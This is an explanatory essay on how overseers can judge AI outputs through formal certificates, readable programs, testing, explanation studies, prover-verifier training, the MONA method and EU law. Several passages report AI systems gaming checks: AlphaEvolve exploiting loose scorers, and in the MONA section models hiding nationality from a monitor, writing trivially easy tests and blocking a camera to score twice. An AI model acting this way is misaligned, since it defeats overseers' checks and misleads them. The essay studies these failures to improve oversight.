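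For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the manuscript's main result. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary in the manuscript. Xena Project notes that OpenAI never claimed the code proved the main result in these cases, but readers who see "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

The statement can also be too long to check easily. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, the Xena Project post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof worked. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports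 large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

Running the check can also take a lot of computing resources. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the reviewer's computer ran out of memory. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists other basic precautions, such as confirming that the build includes the file with the main theorem and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, since a proof with an extra axiom could assume its conclusion.

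The argument that people read may also differ from the one that Lean checked. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the Lean proof takes a different route from the lead manuscript and covers only the existence of one such space, while the manuscripts argue that there are infinitely many. Lean has therefore not yet checked the lead manuscript's argument for why the conjecture fails. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) describes a project to formalise that argument, started by Kim Morrison, a mathematician who helped develop the theory behind it.

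Companies sometimes supply an explanation with the proof. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), human mathematicians write an academic explanation for each of Axiom's formal proofs after the system has finished. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that ten earlier OpenAI proofs each came with a Lean certificate and a walkthrough of the model's reasoning. The certificate can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the walkthrough describes how the model found it.

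### Searching for programs that people can read

Another approach is to search for a readable method instead of only an answer. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A language model writes many short programs, and ordinary software runs them, scores them, and returns the best ones to the model as examples for the next round.

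On one problem, FunSearch looked for the largest possible set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It produced a program that builds a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. On a related problem, the researchers read a program, noticed an unexpected symmetry in its output, and used it to narrow the search and improve the result further. The symmetry would have been harder to spot in a list of points, even though the list would have been just as easy to verify.

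DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applied the same idea to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. It also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google chose this rule over one from a neural network partly because engineers could read it, predict what it would do and fix it.

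The finished program is a complete account of how it builds a set of points or assigns a job, but not of how the language model came to write it. The program may also lie outside the human window. For example, a reader can easily run a ten-line formula full of unexplained constants, but may have no idea why it works.

### Testing designs that nobody can read

Engineers can test a physical device by building and measuring it, even though they cannot prove that it will work. Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues did this in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits* (2024). A neural network predicted how patterns of tiny metal squares would carry radio signals, and a search used these predictions to find patterns with the desired behaviour. The resulting patterns look almost random, and Sengupta has said that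 people cannot really understand them. The team manufactured some of the chips and measured their performance.

Measurement gives weaker support than a certificate because it covers only the cases people try. If a device passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 successful tests support a rate below about 1%, if the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the device.

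An older experiment shows why that condition matters. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could distinguish two tones. It worked very well, and some parts with no apparent connection to the output turned out to be essential. But it was reliable only over roughly the temperature range in which it had evolved, and it performed worse on a different part of the same chip. An engineer who understands a design can often predict such weaknesses, but otherwise someone has to think of testing for them.

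### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the property that someone specified. The corridor labels prove that a route has the lowest total cost, given the listed costs. If rubble has blocked a corridor on that route since the planner last updated its map, the proof is still valid but the robot gets stuck. The lowest-cost route may also be undesirable, for example if it takes a noisy robot past sleeping patients.

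A powerful search tends to find any gap between the property being checked and the purpose of the check, which makes such gaps more serious. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues saw this happen when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). When a scoring program checked a condition only at certain points, for example, AlphaEvolve could find a solution that met the condition there but not in between, so the researchers had to tighten their checkers.

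For many practical questions, a good answer has no property that a checker could test. A checker can confirm the best move in a small chess endgame by looking it up in a precomputed table, but nothing comparable exists for most positions in the middle of a game. Similarly, a hospital can check that a staff rota gives every nurse eleven hours of rest between shifts, but it can't check in the same way whether the rota is fair to the nurse who works every Christmas, and it will have to give that nurse a reason.

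## Deciding what overseers should require

Someone at a hospital has to decide whether to let a program write the staff rota, even if the hospital can't prove that the rota is fair. That person is an overseer, meaning anyone responsible for approving, correcting or stopping what a system does. An overseer can require an explanation, a simpler program, a record of test results, answers that people can check, or the right to approve each step in advance. Each option has defenders, and much of their disagreement is about what explanations are good for.

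### Using only programs that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should avoid using black boxes, programs too complicated or secret for people to follow, for high-stakes decisions. They should instead use interpretable models, which people can read, such as a short list of rules. The usual way to explain a black box is to build a second, simpler program that imitates it. Rudin points out that the imitation can never be perfect, because a perfect readable copy would make the black box unnecessary. If the copy agrees with the original in 90% of cases, its explanations are wrong in the rest, and the reader can't tell which ones.

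A copy that reproduces a system's outputs can still be wrong about how the system produces them. Many US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the formula could have used race as a stand-in for the way COMPAS handles those two factors.

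Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks get 1% of these wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. A judge who reads the three rules can also see that they leave out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves it out too, but many judges may not know that.

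The argument for using readable programs instead of black boxes is strong for data that fit in a table with meaningful columns, where complicated programs often predict no better than simple ones. It is weaker for search, because a program such as the older Stockfish can have a readable evaluation and still choose its moves by a process that nobody could follow. Michie's chess endings showed that readable rules exist for some hard problems but may be impossible to find for others. An overseer can reasonably ask a supplier to build the best readable program first and report how much accuracy the black box adds, since there is little reason to accept a black box that adds none.

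### Accepting a good record without an explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine often relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before researchers worked out its mechanism. Medical theories have also often been wrong, so London thinks careful tests of how well a system performs should count for more than an account of how it works.

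In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want an explanation as a means to something else, and that other means may work better. Someone who suspects discrimination, for example, may learn more from a program's training data and decisions than from its inner workings.

The main weakness of this position is that an excellent record can hide a blind spot. Go programs that could beat any professional lost to a strange strategy that amateurs could learn. The comparison with drugs is also limited, because developers keep changing their programs in a way that aspirin never changes, and each change may make earlier test results out of date.

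Even a partial account of the process can help testers decide what to test, although it can't replace the tests. For example, someone who knows that the last layers of Leela's network favour cautious moves would test it on more positions involving sacrifices.

### Whether people meet the standard themselves

People are also poor at reporting how they reach decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked.

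Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only heard about a situation often named the same influences as people who had been in it. This suggests that both groups drew on common beliefs about what affects a choice. Similarly, an explanation from a different model helps observers predict a language model's behaviour almost as well as the model's own explanation does.

John Zerilli and colleagues concluded in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that demanding more explanation from programs than from people is a double standard. A judge gives reasons for a sentence, not an account of what happened in the judge's brain, and Zerilli and colleagues think similar reasons should be enough from a program. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* similarly recommends that AI in medicine give written justifications citing clinical features, evidence and alternative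 interpretations.

One reply is that a judge's reasons provide accountability even if they don't accurately describe how the judge reached the decision. A higher court can overturn the sentence if the reasons are bad, and lawyers can hold the judge to the same reasons in the next case. Text from a program provides no such accountability unless a person or institution adopts it and answers for it.

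Scale also matters because a thousand hospitals may run the same program and repeat the same mistake, while a doctor's mistaken habit affects only that doctor's patients. But scale makes thorough testing worthwhile, and testers can rerun a program with one fact changed, which they can't do with a judge.

People who share concepts can predict a lot from each other's reasons. If a Go player says that a move threatens to capture stones, other players know which similar positions the remark applies to. The language model LoGos used "atari", the Go term for such a threat, but often misapplied it.

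The double-standard objection is convincing against anyone who demands a complete account of how an answer was reached, since no person could give one. It is much less convincing as a defence of untested reasons, because overseers accept those from people partly for lack of a better option, and they often have a better option with a program.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Overseers often ask for explanations so that people will accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested this with about 100 people in each condition. Participants judged reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from a program about as accurate as they were. For beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the program scored 84%. People who saw the program's advice and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights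 on the words that had influenced the program scored 88%.

The explanations made people more likely to accept the program's advice whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the admission test, people who saw an explanation did worse when the advice was wrong. Explanations written by experts did not significantly improve overall accuracy either.

Newer experiments have found similar effects:

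- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading its explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation did not improve their accuracy.
- Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict incomes or exam results with a language model's help. Neutral explanations made people follow the model significantly more often than its prediction alone did, but no style of explanation significantly changed their accuracy.
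- Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with a program that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected only about 40% of the wrong advice, with or without explanations.

Accuracy did improve in the car experiment, because the program was usually right and people followed it more. But people can improve this way without understanding the advice. Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants one assessment based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications. People followed the advice more when the two agreed, even though agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right in the cases the researchers had chosen. Revealing more of a process can therefore make advice more persuasive without helping people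 find its mistakes.

Explanations can work much better when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 340 people to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. In the largest mazes, the highlighting made people less likely to accept a wrong exit and improved their accuracy. It made no clear difference in smaller mazes, which were easier to solve without help.

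In a follow-up, written directions such as "left, up, right" helped no more than the suggestion alone, presumably because following them took so much effort. When the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants in that group accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. The results suggest that people check advice when checking is easy enough and the answer matters enough to them.

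The mazes were an unusually favourable case because every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly crossed a wall, whereas a rationalisation may contain no visible mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare the highlighted path to showing the future moves behind a chess program's choice. But a path to the exit proves that the exit is right, while one line of chess doesn't prove that a move is right, because it leaves out the opponent's other replies.

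Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, found the same pattern when they reviewed studies covering 29 decision tasks. In five tasks, explanations helped people do better than either they or the program did alone, and in each of these people could use the explanation to verify the answer. In three others, people working with the program also did better than either alone, but they did so even without explanations. The remaining 21 showed no such gain. Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The maze study is also one of the five.

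More recent studies have found similar results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that AI suggestions improved people's judgement when they made checking easier, for instance by narrowing a long text to one specific claim. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people less likely to rely on a language model's incorrect answers.

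Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant when someone has to accept or reject a single answer. That seems right if the person can check the answer. An overseer who has to decide where to use the program, or how to repair it, still needs some accurate information about its process.

In medicine, the evidence on whether explanations improve safety is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 51 studies, of which only six explicitly tested whether explanations were safe. Two found that explanations improved safety, two found that they reduced it, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found reduced safety, clinicians followed 86% of deliberately wrong classifications. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct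 recommendations and reject incorrect ones.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. A requirement for human approval may therefore catch fewer errors than overseers expect.

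### Training systems to give answers that people can check

If people benefit most from explanations they can check, developers could train systems to produce them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They first trained a language model only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes.

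The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In its helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the next round begins.

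Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful solutions also became easier for people to judge, although only this small model had judged them during training. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and much more often correct. But this approach reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call such a loss a legibility tax.

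Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the legibility tax by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping its answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. Kim and Lee used small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

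Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a checkable solution from an account of the model's reasoning. The difference is especially clear in Kim and Lee's design, where a translator writes the solution after another model has found the answer. That solution is a justification, which is useful if people can verify it. However, both methods train on problems with known answers, and there is no answer key for whether a rota is fair.

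### Permitting only steps that an overseer approves

Checking a finished answer may not be enough when a system acts over many steps. Its early steps can change what people later see, or lead to situations that nobody understands well enough to judge. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) therefore propose limiting which plans a system learns. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

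In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + V(s′),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for that action in situation s, and V(s′) is the reward it can expect later from the next situation, s′. A strange first step can therefore become attractive because it leads to a high reward much later, even if nobody understands why. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the expected later reward with an overseer's judgement:

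r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing the action's results. The system can still learn long plans, but training encourages only those whose steps look useful to the overseer at the time.

One of the researchers' experiments shows that an ordinary-looking summary can hide the basis of a decision. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

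With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about those of an otherwise identical English applicant. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The researchers confirmed the problem by changing the nationality and rerunning the model, which supports Krishnan's view that explanations are not always the best way to detect discrimination. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

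In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote code that did better on hidden tests. A third experiment used a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole under a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never did.

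Farquhar and colleagues found that the overseer's approval must not depend on observed results. When they based it on how well a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task, the model began hiding nationality in its summaries again. MONA also does not prevent single-step reward hacking, such as telling the overseer what they want to hear.

The method can also exclude very good plans. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, because experts did not foresee its value. Explicable planning has a similar drawback, since a robot that does what people expect may have to take a worse route. Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA because the possible harm was still limited. Systems have become much more capable since then, so that advice may no longer hold.

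A real overseer would also make mistakes. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid experiment with one that had learned from examples. The best agent trained with this overseer never blocked the camera to score twice, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. It trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so longer training might help.

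MONA makes it more likely that people can understand why each step seemed useful. It does not explain how the network chose each step, because the network can still choose between acceptable steps through a computation that nobody understands.

### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions such as credit assessments. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the leading case, in which a customer could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria and asked about the logic behind it.

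The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". A complex formula is not enough, because the explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The judgment suggests that it may be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

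The words "actually applied" seem to exclude a rationalisation, however convincing. In effect, the Court requires a faithful and intelligible account of the process, though not necessarily of the whole computation. For example, rerunning a credit assessment with a different income would provide the kind of information the Court describes.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and credit:

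- Article 13 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to provide instructions that cover accuracy and limitations.
- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it.
- Article 86 lets people whom a decision significantly affects, and who believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, ask for an explanation. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

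An amendment postponed some of these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it still appears to apply from its original date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The right may therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

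### A procedure, applied to a hospital schedule

An overseer who receives an explanation can take five steps, in this order:

1. Label it as a process account or a justification.
2. State what the system did not examine.
3. Test what the explanation predicts.
4. Require a certificate where one exists.
5. For anything still uncertain, narrow the system's authority or keep its actions reversible.

Suppose a hospital uses a planner to schedule operations. A neural network predicts how long each operation will take, and a search assigns the operations to days, theatres and surgeons. The planner moves one patient's hip replacement from Tuesday to Friday. A language model that is given only the finished schedule generates the explanation that no recovery bed was free on Tuesday.

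The manager in charge of the operating theatres labels the language model's explanation a justification, because the model had no access to the search. Participants in the SameGame study rated a deceptive explanation as more useful than several genuine ones, which is good evidence that people need to be told this. The study did not test labels, so whether a label makes people more careful is a matter of judgement.

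Next, the manager checks the planner's records. The search compared 200,000 schedules, but none of them used the theatres on Saturday, and the planner has no information on each patient's pain. The manager adds both facts to the explanation. Searches certainly leave options unexamined, but this step also rests mainly on judgement, because the experiments on explanations did not measure whether listing omissions improves decisions.

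The manager then tests the claim about the bed by running the planner 20 times under each of three conditions:

| Change | Runs with the operation on Tuesday | Runs with it on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 19 |
| One more recovery bed on Tuesday | 1 | 19 |
| Predicted length cut from three hours to two | 18 | 2 |

The language model's explanation of why the planner moved the operation was wrong, because adding a bed made no difference. The predicted length did matter. The evidence for testing explanations this way is strong, because studies have repeatedly found that language models give plausible explanations that fail such tests.

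The hospital can also certify part of the answer. Its six theatres are each open for eight hours, which gives 48 hours in total. Tuesday's other operations need 49.5 hours, including cleaning. Adding the three-hour hip replacement would bring the total to 52.5 hours and require at least 4.5 hours of overtime, but the hospital allows only four. Anyone can check this arithmetic, which proves that Tuesday has no room for the operation unless another one moves. The maze experiments support giving people something this easy to check. But the proof is only as good as the predicted times, and it does not show why this patient should wait instead of another.

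No certificate can settle who should wait, so the manager limits what the planner may do. The planner can reorder operations within a day, but a person must approve any postponement before the hospital tells the patient, while the decision is still easy to reverse. The radiologists' mistakes and the failures of operators at the Hoogovens steel mill to intervene suggest that approval alone is a weak safeguard. So the manager also asks for the best schedule that keeps the hip replacement on Tuesday, which lets the person deciding see who would wait instead.

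To decide how much authority to leave with the planner, overseers must weigh the harm of a wrong postponement against the drawbacks of slower scheduling. Whoever approves a postponement should tell the patient the reason and answer for the decision if the patient complains.
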